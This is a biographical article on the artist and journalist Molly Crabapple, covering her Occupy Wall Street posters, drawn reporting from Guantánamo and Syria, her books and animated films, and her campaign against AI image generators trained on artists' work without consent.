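# Molly Crabapple: illustrator, journalist and campaigner against generative AI

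## Early work and the Occupy Wall Street posters

Molly Crabapple (born Jennifer Caban in Queens, New York, in 1983) is an American artist and writer. Her work includes protest posters, nightclub murals, illustrated books, animated films and drawn reporting from Guantánamo Bay and the Syrian war. Since 2022 she has also campaigned against AI image generators such as Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL-E, which make pictures from written descriptions. She objects that companies trained these systems on artists' work without asking, and that clients now use them to replace the artists.

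Crabapple (2022) wrote *Beware a world where artists are replaced by robots. It’s starting now*, an op-ed for the Los Angeles Times, as an illustrator. She argued that illustrators' work was precarious, that their wages had not risen for decades, and that they had to fight now if they wanted to stay illustrators. The dispute over image generators is largely about how the illustration trade works and who pays for it.

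### The illustrator's trade

Editorial illustrators make commissioned pictures for articles in newspapers, magazines and websites. In *Editorial illustration*, Kramer describes how an art director invites the illustrator to interpret an idea within set specifications. The client starts with a description in words and ends with a picture that fits the page. An image generator does much the same with a typed prompt. This probably makes editorial work more exposed to competition from AI than the sale of paintings, where the buyer also wants the object.

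Illustrated reportage is journalism in which the reporter draws what she saw, or what witnesses described or photographed, and publishes the drawings with a written account. The drawings are valuable partly because the reporter was there or talked to someone who was. They can also protect the people they show. Poster House's *Utopia in Our Time*, the text of a museum retrospective of Crabapple's posters, gives the example of the 2019 protests in Puerto Rico, which she travelled there to document. Her picture shows students defying the police and a woman banging a pot, without revealing their identities.

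In *How Do You Make a Living, Molly Crabapple?*, a mid-2010s interview with Davis, Crabapple said that original paintings brought in the largest share of her income. The rest came from books, magazines, animations, murals, an online print shop and a column for Vice. By then she had a full-time assistant with benefits and worried about making payroll. She would accept low pay for jobs she cared about, and otherwise took the best offer as long as she could tolerate the client's politics.

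Crabapple also had firm views about what artists should charge. WNYC's *Molly Crabapple's Rules for Creative Success (And Yours)* (2014) was a radio discussion of fifteen rules she had written for the website Boing Boing. A reader copied some of them into *Amanda Palmer*, a thread on the site's forum. One was that artists should be "a mercenary towards people with money" and generous to good people without it. Another was that artists should never work free for the rich, even if they can afford to, because it damages the labour market for other creators. Someone with these views would be unlikely to welcome generative AI that undercuts illustrators on behalf of a large company.

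### Outside the art schools

Crabapple grew up seeing drawing as a job. Her mother worked in an office by day, designing packaging for toys such as Cabbage Patch Kids, and freelanced at home through the night. Crabapple told Davis that, given this example, it would have been silly to ask whether art could make money.

She enrolled at Manhattan's Fashion Institute of Technology and left before the end of the first year. Her first job was drawing covers for Screw magazine. At 20 she was searching Craigslist for work and found that Playgirl paid $800 for an illustration, which felt to her like success. She also worked as an artist's model and burlesque performer. Much of her memoir, *Drawing Blood*, is about this period.

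In 2005, tired of formal sketch classes, Crabapple and the illustrator A. V. Phibes founded Dr. Sketchy's Anti-Art School, a life-drawing class run as a cabaret, in Williamsburg, Brooklyn. *Fun ‘N’ Dames* (Elkin, 2026), a review that Heeb magazine first printed in 2007, describes burlesque performers and tattooed men posing for large crowds, with drinks and parlour games. By then Crabapple claimed nearly a dozen branches around the world, and her Dr. Sketchy's colouring book included advice on opening another. By 2010 the school had roughly 150 licensees.

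She then spent four years as house artist at the Box, a Manhattan nightclub with a rich clientele. She told Davis that her first $6,000 fee from the club was "a big shift". According to Poster House, her illustrations there celebrated the performers but were critical of the audience.

This route left her with a low opinion of credentials. In an interview for The New Republic's *How Occupy Changed Contemporary Art*, she called the expectation that a legitimate artist should hold a master's degree "revoltingly classist", given what the degree costs. In 2014, she told Gerrard in *A Conversation With Matt Taibbi and Molly Crabapple* that art was a mixture of "blue-collar labor and metaphysics", and that she felt contempt for famous artists who hired other people to make their work. She already believed, eight years before the op-ed on AI, that artists must make their work themselves.

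Crabapple taught herself to crosshatch from Arthur L. Guptill's *Rendering in Pen and Ink*, using a 1976 edition of a book first published in 1928. Crosshatching builds up shade from sets of parallel ink lines laid across one another, with closer lines making darker patches. Poster House names Toulouse-Lautrec's nightlife pictures and Goya's darker fantasies as influences, and Centro's *Molly Crabapple*, a short institutional profile, adds Diego Rivera and Rafael Tufiño. Bruegel and Aubrey Beardsley also influenced her. Her drawings are crowded and ornate, full of tentacles, cats and small animals in top hats. She likes what goes wrong in ink, and spoke to The New Republic of "a real beauty in the flaws". Image generators would later imitate her recognisable style.

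No gallery was offering Crabapple a solo show, so she raised money from the public. For *Week in Hell*, in September 2011, she shut herself in a New York hotel room for five days, covered the walls with paper and drew on them. Beale's *Molly Crabapple’s Week in Hell, Covering The Walls With Art* reproduces her pitch, in which she said she wanted to see what happens when an artist "draws beyond the limits of their endurance". On Kickstarter, 745 backers gave more than $20,000. She filled 270 square feet of paper, and according to Laughing Squid's *Molly Crabapple’s Week in Hell, Mini-Documentary*, the backers had bought all of it in advance.

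### Occupy Wall Street

That same month, on 17 September, Occupy Wall Street activists began camping in Zuccotti Park in lower Manhattan to protest against inequality and the power of finance. They held the park until 15 November, according to Princeton University's *The Occuprint Portfolio* (2014). Crabapple lived across the street. She was sceptical at first, then opened her apartment to journalists who needed coffee, Wi-Fi and somewhere to file copy. She also drew the protesters. *Eye Candy (8)* (Nelson, 2011) reproduced some of these sketches with captions. In one, before a march, a woman shows the crowd a lawyers' phone number written on her stomach. The sketches were an early form of Crabapple's illustrated reportage, though she was not yet writing accounts to accompany them.

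The Occupy posters made Crabapple well known. In *Medici is the Crowd*, an essay for Rhizome, she recalled noticing that the movement had few graphics and drawing "a clunky octopus" with the slogan "Fight the Vampire Squid". The squid came from Matt Taibbi's 2009 Rolling Stone article "The Great American Bubble Machine", which called the investment bank Goldman Sachs "a great vampire squid wrapped around the face of humanity". Glenn (2011) posted her version in *Fight the Vampire Squid* on 4 October, less than three weeks into the occupation. She gave it away as a large download, a stencil and vector art, and the magazine Guernica quotes her telling followers to "stick [it] on everything".

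Posters of Crabapple's squid traveled through New York's streets, and Taibbi himself had bootleg shirts made from the design, as she recounted with evident pleasure in 2014. It is hard to say how much of the squid's fame came from her drawing, because Taibbi's phrase was already well known. RealClearHistory's *Matt Taibbi Is Still an Outsider* (2023) describes activists marching on Goldman's headquarters with squids and hand-painted signs of their own.

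Crabapple let strangers copy her work, and she was delighted when a writer she admired copied it without asking. I think this is more compatible with the later charge that AI companies stole from artists than it first appears.

Crabapple had put the squid online for anyone to use, in support of a movement with little money. This fits the rule about being generous to good people and mercenary towards rich ones. Both allow plenty of copying, depending on whether the artist consents and who profits.

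Posters also let Crabapple respond quickly to events at the protests. After police destroyed books from the camp's library in their raid on Zuccotti Park, she angrily drew the Wall Street bull eating books. A friend printed the picture, and demonstrators were carrying it within an hour of her drawing it, according to The Village Voice's *Molly Crabapple On ‘Shell Game,’ Her Surreal Take On the Financial Crisis*.

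Her best-known poster after the squid advertised a general strike on May Day 2012. She made it with John Leavitt, a regular collaborator, and Melissa Dowell. It shows a woman holding up a lit match, a pun on "strike" and a reference to the women and girls who walked out of the Bryant & May match factory in London in 1888. The black cats beside her stand for wildcat strikes, which workers call without their union's approval. Activists pasted copies on construction sites and in subway stations. Occuprint, which published much of the movement's poster art, included the design in a portfolio of thirty-one screenprints, in an edition of 100. The Museum of Modern Art acquired the portfolio in 2013. Crabapple told Gerrard that seeing the poster pasted up around the world meant far more to her than any gallery show.

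Until then she had mostly kept politics out of her art. "Before Occupy I felt like using my art for activist causes was exploitive", she told The Village Voice in March 2012, but the movement, which was on her own street, "allowed me to engage my art in politics". She gave The New Republic two other reasons: she had feared that full-time activists would not take a former nude model seriously, and the failure of the protests against the Iraq War had made political art look like grandstanding. In Coilhouse's *Molly Crabapple Discusses Art, Occupy, and "Shell Game"*, she dated the start of the change to an earlier job at the Box's London club, where she painted parodies of the British class system on the walls while the journalist Laurie Penny showed her the student occupations.

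### Shell Game

Crabapple's posters took a couple of hours, but she also wanted to put the same politics into large paintings that took longer and needed money up front. In her Rhizome essay, she explains that galleries sell single objects at prices most people cannot pay, so a large following is of little use to an artist whose followers are not rich. Working as an illustrator made matters worse, because it was "like a neon stamp" of illegitimacy in the art world.

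Crabapple's solution was to sell many small things alongside each big one. The Kickstarter campaign for *Shell Game*, launched in March 2012, offered four kinds of reward: access, such as livestreams and parties; artifacts, such as used brushes and palettes; cheap art objects, such as postcards and poker chips; and the paintings themselves. Backers who gave $20 got the livestreams and some fake money she had designed. She asked for $30,000, reached it in two days and finished with $64,799. But she warned Davis that a Kickstarter artist becomes "a shipping fulfillment company", with months of parcels to track.

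Each of the nine main paintings measured six feet by four and took about a month. Crabapple drew a thumbnail and a black-and-white sketch, then made a version in ink and watercolour, and finally painted in acrylic on a wood panel. A large female figure in the middle stood for an ideal, and tiny animals around her built it up or tore it down. The first, *Great American Bubble Machine*, took its title from Taibbi's article and showed a goddess of the market made of bubbles. Another turned English protesters into foxes and the Metropolitan Police into hounds.

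The show ran from 14 to 23 April 2013 in a former men's clothing shop on the Lower East Side, and it sold out. Laughing Squid's *The Shell Game, Solo Art Show by Molly Crabapple* reported that collectors had bought six of the paintings before it opened. Crowdfunding had not done away with wealthy buyers, and three patrons had bought paintings through the Kickstarter campaign itself. But Crabapple had not planned around such sales. She wrote in the Rhizome essay that she was not concerned with whether the paintings sold and only wanted to be able to make them without going broke. The New Republic counted her among a "vanguard" of artists working outside the big-collector system. A year earlier, she had described herself to Coilhouse as "an essentially capitalist little hustler" and "still a working illustrator".

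### The arrest

On 17 September 2012 Crabapple joined a march for Occupy's first anniversary, more out of loyalty than hope, and was arrested. Police made more than 180 arrests in all, according to The Nation's *More Than 180 Arrested on Occupy Wall Street’s First Anniversary*. In *My arrest at Occupy Wall Street*, an opinion piece for CNN, Crabapple (2012) says she was on the sidewalk, two blocks from home, when an officer led her into the street and handcuffed her. She learned only that night that the charge was blocking traffic. She spent ten hours in custody, in a five-by-seven-foot cell she shared with other women.

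CBR's *Molly Crabapple arrested in Occupy anniversary protest* records that she tweeted "Can't wait to draw this" from the police van. She ended up writing about the arrest before drawing it, and later told Gerrard that her writing career began there. Magazines started to commission words and pictures from her together.

Crabapple drew the cover for Matt Taibbi's 2014 book *The Divide*, about unequal justice for rich and poor. It shows a clockwork figure of Justice feeding people through a meat grinder. A wealthy collector offered to buy the original. Crabapple told Gerrard that he thought it was patriotic and said he loved Americana.

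## Drawn reporting, books and animated films

Crabapple already had some of a reporter's habits when magazines began asking her to write as well as draw, because each *Shell Game* painting had involved travel, research and interviews. She later wrote, according to Guernica's *Up in Arms*, that she had been learning "a skill I'd told myself I wasn't good enough to attempt". In 2012 she made *Discordia*, a book about the Greek financial crisis, with Laurie Penny. She told Segal (2015), in *Illustrator draws out Syrian life under Islamic State rule*, that the book taught her to draw riot police and street fighting.

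### Guantánamo

In June 2013 Crabapple went to the US naval base at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba for Vice. The military had imprisoned nearly 800 Muslim men there since 2002, most without charge. It still held 166, of whom 106 were on hunger strike. Crabapple was there to draw the pre-trial hearings of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, the accused organiser of the September 11 attacks, before a military commission. The court does not allow photographs or filming. According to *Sketching Injustice* (Steinhauer, 2013), Janet Hamlin's sketches had for years been the only visual record of the proceedings until Crabapple arrived.

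In The Paris Review's *Drawing Gitmo* (2013), Crabapple described sketching the Guantánamo courtroom through three layers of soundproof glass. The sound came from a monitor on a forty-second delay, which gave censors time to cut classified information. Mohammed sat farthest away, and at first she could study him through opera glasses. He had dyed his beard orange with fruit juice, and he stared back at her and rubbed his nose. On the second day guards confiscated the glasses as "prohibited ocular amplification", along with a pair that Hamlin had used for three years. A security officer had to approve each drawing before it left the room. In VICE's *It Don't Gitmo Better Than This*, her first long article on the base, Crabapple added that officers left Post-it notes in her sketchbook where she had misspelled a name.

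Crabapple told Thompson, in *Guantanamo Bay Through The Eyes Of Artist Molly Crabapple*, that Hamlin was "becoming a camera", which she thought very important. She herself wanted an "emotional and evocative and almost jarring" picture of what it felt like to be there, and she scribbled lines that struck her during the hearing onto her sketches. Hamlin's drawings are probably better evidence for the details of a session, while Crabapple's are more useful for understanding how the base managed its visitors. Press officers gathered round whenever she sat down to draw, and if she tweeted about the base, they read the tweet aloud to her.

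Her article is mostly about Nabil Hadjarab, an Algerian prisoner who had lived in France as a child. The US had cleared him for release in 2007, but six years later he was still at Guantánamo, on hunger strike, and guards were strapping him to a chair twice a day to feed him through a tube. Base rules barred reporters from speaking to prisoners, and the Department of Defense would not discuss individual cases, so Crabapple relied on Hadjarab's lawyer, Cori Crider, and on leaked tribunal transcripts. She told readers this and warned them that everyone involved was biased. When the chief prosecutor, General Mark Martins, told reporters that only 20 of the 166 prisoners could be charged with anything, Crabapple asked him to repeat it.

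She also spent seven hours drawing Camp X-Ray, the abandoned cages where the first prisoners had lived in 2002, and nearly passed out from the heat and the mosquitoes. In *Molly Crabapple Draws Guantanamo's Camp X-Ray*, she wrote that her press escort hated seeing the media use the camp to sum up Guantánamo.

After the first article, a Defense Department spokesman phoned Crabapple's editor to complain that she had made him look like "a tool", and a former camp doctor sent her more than a hundred hostile tweets. The base still let her return. On 28 August a military plane took Hadjarab to Algeria, and by the next day Crabapple was back for a guided tour of the prisons. The rules barred her from drawing security cameras, multiple buildings or almost anyone's face. In the van afterwards, press officers went through her sketchbook and deleted photographs from her camera.

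In the last hours of this visit she finally saw some prisoners, through a one-way mirror and two layers of fence. They were thin, bearded, middle-aged men, joking and getting ready to pray. One wore headphones. She had seven minutes to draw them before the guards moved her on. She drew black scribbles in place of their faces to get the drawings past the censors.

The scribbles comply with the rule while showing readers that it existed. A photographer with the same seven minutes would probably have got no usable pictures. Crabapple told Snaije that taking a permitted photograph at Guantánamo was "like playing a game of Twister", because the security rules were so specific about what could not appear. An artist can leave out a camera she isn't allowed to show and draw everything else, but readers have to trust her, since they usually have no photograph to compare with the drawing.

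She covered the hunger strike repeatedly. The Daily Beast's *Molly Crabapple Sketches Gitmo's Hunger Strikers* pairs one prisoner's account of force-feeding with a military spokesman's reply that most of what the prisoners said was "patently false".

### Raqqa, Mosul and Aleppo

At Guantánamo Crabapple had at least been in the room. For her best-known work on Syria, she drew from pictures on someone else's phone.

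She had started reporting on the war in 2013, from refugee camps in Lebanon. She told Democracy Now! that she had seen a unity between the Syrian protests of 2011 and those in Greece and New York, but that, given what followed, she now found the comparison "slightly frivolous". She got to know a young man in Raqqa, in northern Syria, on Twitter, where he wrote under the pseudonym Marwan Hisham. The Islamic State, or ISIS, had made the city its capital, and foreign journalists could not work there. In the summer of 2014 she asked Hisham for photographs to draw from. He had none but offered to take some, Crabapple told Yar in *Brothers of the Gun*. A few weeks later he texted her a picture from inside an ISIS-controlled hospital.

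Hisham was well placed for this work because he sold internet access in his uncle's café, mostly to ISIS fighters, using a satellite dish he had bought with $2,000 from his family's tomato and aubergine harvest. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Graphic memoir illustrates new frontiers in ISIS coverage* (2018), he described the "silly tricks" he used to stay safe. His phone held religious songs that ISIS permitted, so if a fighter challenged him, he could delete the photograph and play a song.

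Crabapple and Hisham chose the scenes together and were in touch every day. Hisham told Bucher (2017), in *Graphic Journalists and Illustrators Draw Alternative Narratives in Syria*, that he shot short videos around some of the places to help her see them as he did. Crabapple then drew the scenes in pen, ink and watercolour. The first of the nine Raqqa drawings shows the city's clock tower. The two peasant figures on top are headless, and ISIS slogans cover the blackened base. Hisham also photographed bread queues, children searching rubbish for things to sell, and men sitting outside trying to get Wi-Fi. Crabapple told Segal that "people live lives, even in war zones", and neither she nor Hisham wanted more pictures of rubble and gunmen.

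Vanity Fair published the Raqqa drawings online in October 2014, with short captions by Hisham, who was not named. He then travelled to Mosul in Iraq, and later to Aleppo, for two more sets of drawings, which appeared in February and July 2015. He wrote a full article for the Aleppo set about the city he had known as a student. Image generators would later imitate the Aleppo drawings.

Crabapple was frank about the limits of this method. She had never before worked mainly from another person's photographs, and she told Segal she always felt "very through a glass darkly". She also used her own judgement, rather than the photographs alone, in choosing colours. Snaije describes her drawings of Raqqa as warm yellow and those of Mosul as starker blue, and Crabapple said much of this came from a feel for the emotion of a place.

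She had not been to Mosul, but former residents told her that the drawings felt real. She called this "the ultimate test of my work" in an interview with The World (2015). Their reaction is good evidence that she had got the streets and mood right, but not that a particular scene took place. For that, readers had to rely on Hisham's photographs and on a magazine that could not safely identify him. Some of the photographs contained facts that a reporter might check elsewhere. In Mosul, for example, ISIS had seized shops from Christians and Shia Muslims and marked them with letters for the former owner's religion.

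Drawing may have made it harder to work out where Hisham had stood, but it did little to protect him, because ISIS could have killed him just for taking the picture. He took that risk in Raqqa while Crabapple worked in New York. Once, when ISIS was closing the internet cafés, he wrote to her that he had fifteen minutes left online and was happy they had met. She then heard nothing from him for about a week.

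Elsewhere she drew people in person. In 2015 Doctors Without Borders took her to the Domeez refugee camp in Iraq, where nearly every family she spoke to wanted to leave for Europe. Smithsonian Magazine reproduces a sketch of a mother and daughter about to flee Syria, with their words "I will bring nothing with me" written on the page.

### Brothers of the Gun

Hisham left Raqqa for Istanbul when ISIS began raiding homes in search of spies. He and Crabapple could now meet regularly, and they turned their collaboration into a book, *Brothers of the Gun*. One World, an imprint of Random House, published it in May 2018.

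*Brothers of the Gun* is Hisham's memoir, told through his friendship with two other working-class students, Nael and Tareq. In 2011 the three joined the first protests against Bashar al-Assad and poured Coca-Cola into one another's eyes to relieve the effects of tear gas. Five years later, according to Penguin Random House's summary of the book, government soldiers had killed one of them, another had become an Islamist revolutionary, and Hisham was a journalist in exile.

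Hisham wrote in English, his second language. Crabapple told Yar that "every single sentence was a negotiation", and that Hisham art-directed the drawings, which she considered both of theirs. Hisham found it hard to decide what to leave out because he did not want to endanger his friends and uncle, who were in the book.

Crabapple was now drawing many places that he had not photographed. In Good Trouble's *Where Cameras Cannot Go*, she lists some of those she had to draw from his memory: checkpoints, the religious school he hated as a child, and a room of enslaved Yezidi women. She interviewed him, made a sketch, and changed it when he corrected her. They also went through hundreds of YouTube videos, frame by frame, until he agreed that a drawing looked like Syria.

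This is careful work, but not all of it could be checked independently. Videos can confirm what a street or a uniform looked like, but when a drawing showed what happened in a particular room, the person correcting it was also the witness. Crabapple made 82 drawings, to match the number of etchings in Goya's *Disasters of War*, and told Yar that Goya reached "a deeper truth about war" than photojournalism could. She did not claim that her pictures were copies of reality. Drawings made on this principle are closer to a memoir's prose than to news photographs, and it seems fair to judge them that way.

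Reviewers were mostly enthusiastic about *Brothers of the Gun*. Kirkus Reviews called it "a sharp, searing view of war from the front lines". The Columbia Journalism Review's writer, who had reported on the war against ISIS, recalled that many of the journalists who rushed to the front had missed half the story because they could not see life on the other side. She thought that the conversations Hisham overheard with fighters would have been lost without him. In Book Marks' selection of reviews, one critic preferred the smudged black-and-white drawings to the "sometimes lurid" colour of the magazine work. Another critic admired the drawings' range but found that the blots of ink, made to look like blood, sometimes sensationalised scenes that were already dramatic enough.

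In September 2018 the book made the National Book Award longlist for nonfiction (Los Angeles Times, 2018). It did not win, but The New York Times named it a Notable Book.

### Drawing Blood

Crabapple's memoir, *Drawing Blood*, came out in December 2015. Her earlier books were mostly comics, such as *Scarlett Takes Manhattan* (2009) with John Leavitt, and collections of her art. *Drawing Blood* is full-length prose, with illustrations she made for it. It covers her years in burlesque and modelling, the September 11 attacks, the 2008 crash, Occupy, Hurricane Sandy, and her later reporting from Guantánamo and Syria.

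Deb Olin Unferth wrote in The New York Times that the book "reads like a notebook of New York" and stood out because it was really one long description of what Crabapple drew and why. Brian Castner, in The Daily Beast, called it "a remarkable read" and was more taken with the sex and with the story of a shy girl from Queens who made herself into Molly Crabapple. Crabapple treats sex and drawing as closely connected. In Truthout's *From Nightclub Artist to Graphic Journalist*, she said that her "naked girl work" had made her a better artist, and that the right to look at people and draw them had historically belonged to men.

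In October 2016 Time magazine named her one of its Next Generation Leaders, praising her drawings as "slow-media commentary" in a fast-media climate.

### The animated films

Crabapple makes films with the Canadian musician Max Fractal and the film-maker Jim Batt. Their first was *I Have Your Heart*, a stop-motion film based on one of Fractal's songs. More than 400 Kickstarter backers gave $17,000 towards it in 2011. In 2015 they made five political videos for the website Fusion, including one on the policing of minor offences in New York. In these videos, the viewer watches Crabapple draw a picture, then sees parts of it move, while she makes the argument in a voice-over.

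Later films often had a better-known narrator. Crabapple illustrated *Slavery to Mass Incarceration* (2015), a history narrated by Bryan Stevenson, director of the legal charity Equal Justice Initiative. It runs from the enslavement of Black Americans to today's prisons. Drawing suits this subject because it can show the period before photography and the present day in one style. In *The War on Drugs Is an Epic Fail* (2016), made for The New York Times, the rapper Jay-Z argues that federal drug laws under Richard Nixon, and Nelson Rockefeller's laws in New York, targeted Black people and helped fill prisons.

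Most of the animated films are campaign films. Sharp As Knives, the company behind them, lists the American Civil Liberties Union, Human Rights Watch and a nurses' union among its clients. The films have more in common with the Occupy posters than with the Guantánamo sketches, and are unlikely to present the opposing case. In *A Message from the Future*, a seven-minute film for The Intercept, Congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez speaks from a couple of decades in the future in support of the Green New Deal, a programme of climate and jobs policies. Fox News reported in 2020 that the film had been nominated for an Emmy.

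*The Zo*, an animated series for The Marshall Project, a news organisation that covers criminal justice, is closer to reporting. Narrated by the actor Michael K. Williams, it presents prisoners' accounts of how guards and wardens make people inside lose their grip on reality. The citation for one of its awards, Online News Association's *The Zo*, notes that even journalists who get into a prison see only "a highly edited version of life inside". Crabapple had faced the same problem on her tour of Guantánamo. The series also won a gold medal for its use of video in the Society for News Design's digital competition (The Marshall Project, 2021).

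Sharp As Knives and Penguin Random House's biography of Crabapple both say her animations won two Emmys. A biography from Girls Write Now, a writing charity, mentions only three nominations, perhaps because it is older. All three sources list an Edward R. Murrow Award, a prize for broadcast and digital journalism.

### The Bund and In These Times

Crabapple's latest book, *Here Where We Live Is Our Country: The Story of the Jewish Bund*, is a history of the Jewish Labor Bund, a secular socialist party founded in the Russian Empire in 1897. The Bund held that Jews should fight for their rights in the countries where they already lived, a principle known in Yiddish as *doikayt*, or "hereness". Crabapple, a socialist and an opponent of Zionism, has often said she admires the Bund. She worked on the book from at least 2019, and Random House published it in April 2026. It entered the New York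 Times hardcover nonfiction list at number four.

On 6 August 2026 the left-wing magazine In These Times announced that Crabapple would be the first artist-at-large in its fifty-year history. It created the post with the Puffin Foundation and promised her work in every print issue from that autumn. Ari Bloomekatz, the magazine's interim executive director, wrote that her art "will not merely sit beside our journalism" but would be a main part of it. The magazine also used the announcement to raise money, offering a signed print of her first cover to anyone who gave $1,000 or more.

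## The charge that image generators were built on stolen art

In 2022 Crabapple noticed images online that looked uncannily like her portraits of protesters and her drawings of the Aleppo skyline. Hyperallergic's *Can Artists Stop the AI Slop Machine?* reports that she typed her name into DALL-E, DreamStudio and Stable Diffusion, and each returned a crude version of her Aleppo drawing. "It's not a good knockoff", she told the site. Marwan Hisham had gone to Aleppo for the original, which she drew by hand. No AI company had asked her permission to use it.

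### From a name to a style

An image generator learns from training data made up of pictures paired with captions. Most of the captions come from the short descriptions that web pages attach to images. For a published illustration, the description often includes the artist's name.

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which learns to make pictures by training on noisy ones. During training, a program compresses a picture and adds random noise, like the static on an old television. A neural network receives the noisy picture with its caption and estimates which part is noise. The program compares this estimate with the noise it added, then slightly adjusts the network's parameters, the hundreds of millions of numbers that determine its output, to improve its next estimate. It repeats this with an enormous number of pictures.

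The caption helps because it narrows down what the picture probably looks like. The network does better if it predicts fur and ears when the caption includes "cat", and spattered ink and crowded figures when it includes "Molly Crabapple". No programmer has to define her style, because the parameters come to link her name with whatever her captioned pictures have in common.

To make a new picture, the generator starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, usually over a few dozen steps, using the prompt where training used a caption. Many systems also compute the network's estimate without the prompt and exaggerate the difference between the two estimates. This strengthens the effect of an artist's name in the prompt and may be why some imitations look like caricatures. In an interview for Marketplace's *Artists warn of the harm AI-generated illustrations can do to their careers*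 (2023), Crabapple gave the example prompt "street in New York City drawn by Molly Crabapple" and called the result a "crazy robot knockoff" of a style she had spent her life developing.

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen typed her own name into an image generator and got the black bangs, striped shirt and wide eyes of her comic-strip heroine. Andersen (2022), in *The Alt-Right Manipulated My Comic. Then A.I. Claimed It*, objected to "reducing my life's work to an algorithm". Artists generally want a credit beside their work online, but those credits probably made their work easier for image generators to imitate.

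### The 2022 op-ed

Crabapple published an op-ed in the Los Angeles Times on 21 December 2022, shortly after artists had covered the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site, with anti-AI graphics to protest its decision to allow generated pictures. She wrote that AI could replace illustrators only "through a massive theft". In her account, the German nonprofit LAION took 5.8 billion images from the web without their creators' knowledge, then gave them to companies that trained image generators on them. She had found her own art and photographs of her face in LAION's databases. She wanted datasets such as LAION-5B deleted and rebuilt from voluntarily submitted work, and any model trained on copyrighted art withdrawn by the company that made it.

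Most of this was broadly right, but some details were imprecise. LAION-5B is a list of web addresses, each with a caption and some technical data, and contains no pictures. EFF, a digital-rights group, more accurately describes the images as "indexed" by LAION. This helps LAION less than one might expect, because it had to download the pictures to check that the captions matched them. Anyone training a model then had to download them again, so both made copies.

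LAION published the dataset for anyone to use, although Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had helped to fund the work. Document Journal (2023), in an article about Crabapple's campaign, called LAION's nonprofit status a "fig leaf". That status later helped LAION in court. In September 2024 a Hamburg court rejected a photographer's claim against LAION, ruling that a German copyright exception for scientific research covered its download of his picture.

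In the op-ed, Crabapple wrote that Stability AI, Lensa, Midjourney and DALL-E had trained on datasets "such as LAION-5B". Stable Diffusion's developers did use LAION-5B, and Lensa was a phone app built on Stable Diffusion. Midjourney's founder said in 2022 that the company had scraped the internet without seeking artists' consent. OpenAI said only that DALL-E 2 learned from a mixture of public and licensed images, so its use of LAION-5B remains unproven. Crabapple also quoted the animator Hayao Miyazaki calling AI art an "insult to life itself", but he said this in 2016, years before these generators existed, about a computer-animated figure dragging itself along by its head.

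The weakest part of Crabapple's charge was her description of the process. She wrote that the AI "mashes together" existing art, which suggests a collage, but a trained generator runs without the dataset and has no folder of pictures to cut up. Her claim that AI could not function without artists' work was stronger. It is true of artists as a group, but removing one illustrator's work from several billion images would change little except how the system responds to her name. This makes it hard to say how much any one artist should be paid.

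LAION did take the dataset offline in December 2023, but for a different reason. Researchers at Stanford had found that it included links to child sexual abuse images. In August 2024 LAION released a cleaned version, still not limited to work that artists had volunteered. Withdrawing the models would be even harder, because Stability AI had let anyone download Stable Diffusion, and people with copies can keep running them whatever happens to the company or the dataset.

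### "The greatest art heist in history"

In May 2023 Crabapple and the Center for Artistic Inquiry and Reporting issued an open letter asking publishers not to use AI images. ArtDependence's *Restrict AI Illustration from Publishing* reproduces the text. The letter reuses some of the op-ed's sentences and adds a better slogan for the theft charge, calling the training of image generators "the greatest art heist in history".

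Crabapple repeated the charge on the television programme 60 Minutes on 22 February 2026, in a report on the AI artist Refik Anadol. She said in CBS News' *AI artist Refik Anadol uses massive datasets and AI* that art thieves usually take one to three paintings, but the AI companies "stole billions and billions of images". She called the popular generators "corporate plagiarism bots" and said that museums, galleries and auction houses should refuse to buy or show AI art trained on other artists' work without consent or compensation. Her campaign had until then mostly addressed publishers, but she was now also making demands of the art world, which had once looked down on her for being an illustrator.

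People were already arguing about the word "heist" before the open letter. The day after the op-ed appeared, the software developer Simon Willison posted a remark by the digital-rights advocate Danny O'Brien (Willison, 2022). O'Brien said that a 4.2 GiB file "isn't a heist of every single artwork on the Internet", but a summary of what people know about art, which everyone should be able to use.

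His arithmetic is sound. A 4.2 GiB file holds about 4.5 billion bytes, and Stable Diffusion's developers trained the model on roughly two billion images. That leaves a little over two bytes per image, about enough for two letters of the alphabet. An ordinary picture on a web page might take up 100,000 bytes. No method of compression could fit two billion recognisable pictures into that space.

Stable Diffusion can reproduce some of the images it was trained on. For *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues took the captions of the 350,000 images that appeared most often in its training data and generated 500 pictures from each caption. They got near-copies of about a hundred of the originals. That is only about three in ten thousand, from a sample chosen to make copying likely, so most artists' pictures probably can't be recovered this way. But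 an image reposted on many websites, such as a successful protest poster, is at greater risk.

O'Brien's calculation also doesn't answer Crabapple's main complaint, which is that companies copied the pictures to train the system. They did so regardless of how little of each picture remains in the finished file.

The writer Sean Bonner replied to the 60 Minutes interview two weeks later in *CHANGING THE CONVERSATION ON ART + AI*. He argues that theft means depriving an owner of something, and the owner of a copied picture still has it. He cites Thomas Jefferson's comparison of an idea to a candle flame, which can light another candle without going out. He points out that even when record companies sued people for sharing music files, they sued for copyright infringement, not theft. He also thinks that calling it theft lets specific companies escape scrutiny, because the charge also condemns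 the technology and every artist who uses it.

Bonner is right about the ordinary legal meaning of theft. The philosopher Trystan Goetze defends a different one in *AI Art is Theft* (2024) and concludes that image generators involve an unethical kind of labour theft. On this view, the companies wrongly took the benefit of artists' work, even if the artists still have their drawings. This is closer to Crabapple's objection that rich companies took her work without asking and now sell a substitute for it.

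Bonner's factual correction only partly succeeds. Crabapple told 60 Minutes that no artist had been asked for consent, paid or credited, and he calls this "demonstrably overstated". His main example is Shutterstock, a stock-picture agency that pays contributors when it licenses their work for AI training. He says hundreds of thousands opted in, but Shutterstock included contributors by default and later let them opt out. He also mentions a settlement between Universal Music and the AI music company Udio that lets artists choose whether to take part. In 2023 Crabapple had told Marketplace that AI companies went after artists because other industries had "meaner lawyers". The settlement somewhat supports her, since a record company won terms that illustrators have not been offered.

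The critic Jerry Saltz thinks training AI on other artists' work is fair. "All art comes from other art", he says in CBS News' *When AI becomes a paintbrush, is it art?*. His argument applies to Crabapple too, since she learned crosshatching from a manual and borrowed openly from Goya and Toulouse-Lautrec. Saltz nonetheless calls AI art "an average of averages" and dismissed Anadol's installation at New York's Museum of Modern Art as a "half-million-dollar screensaver".

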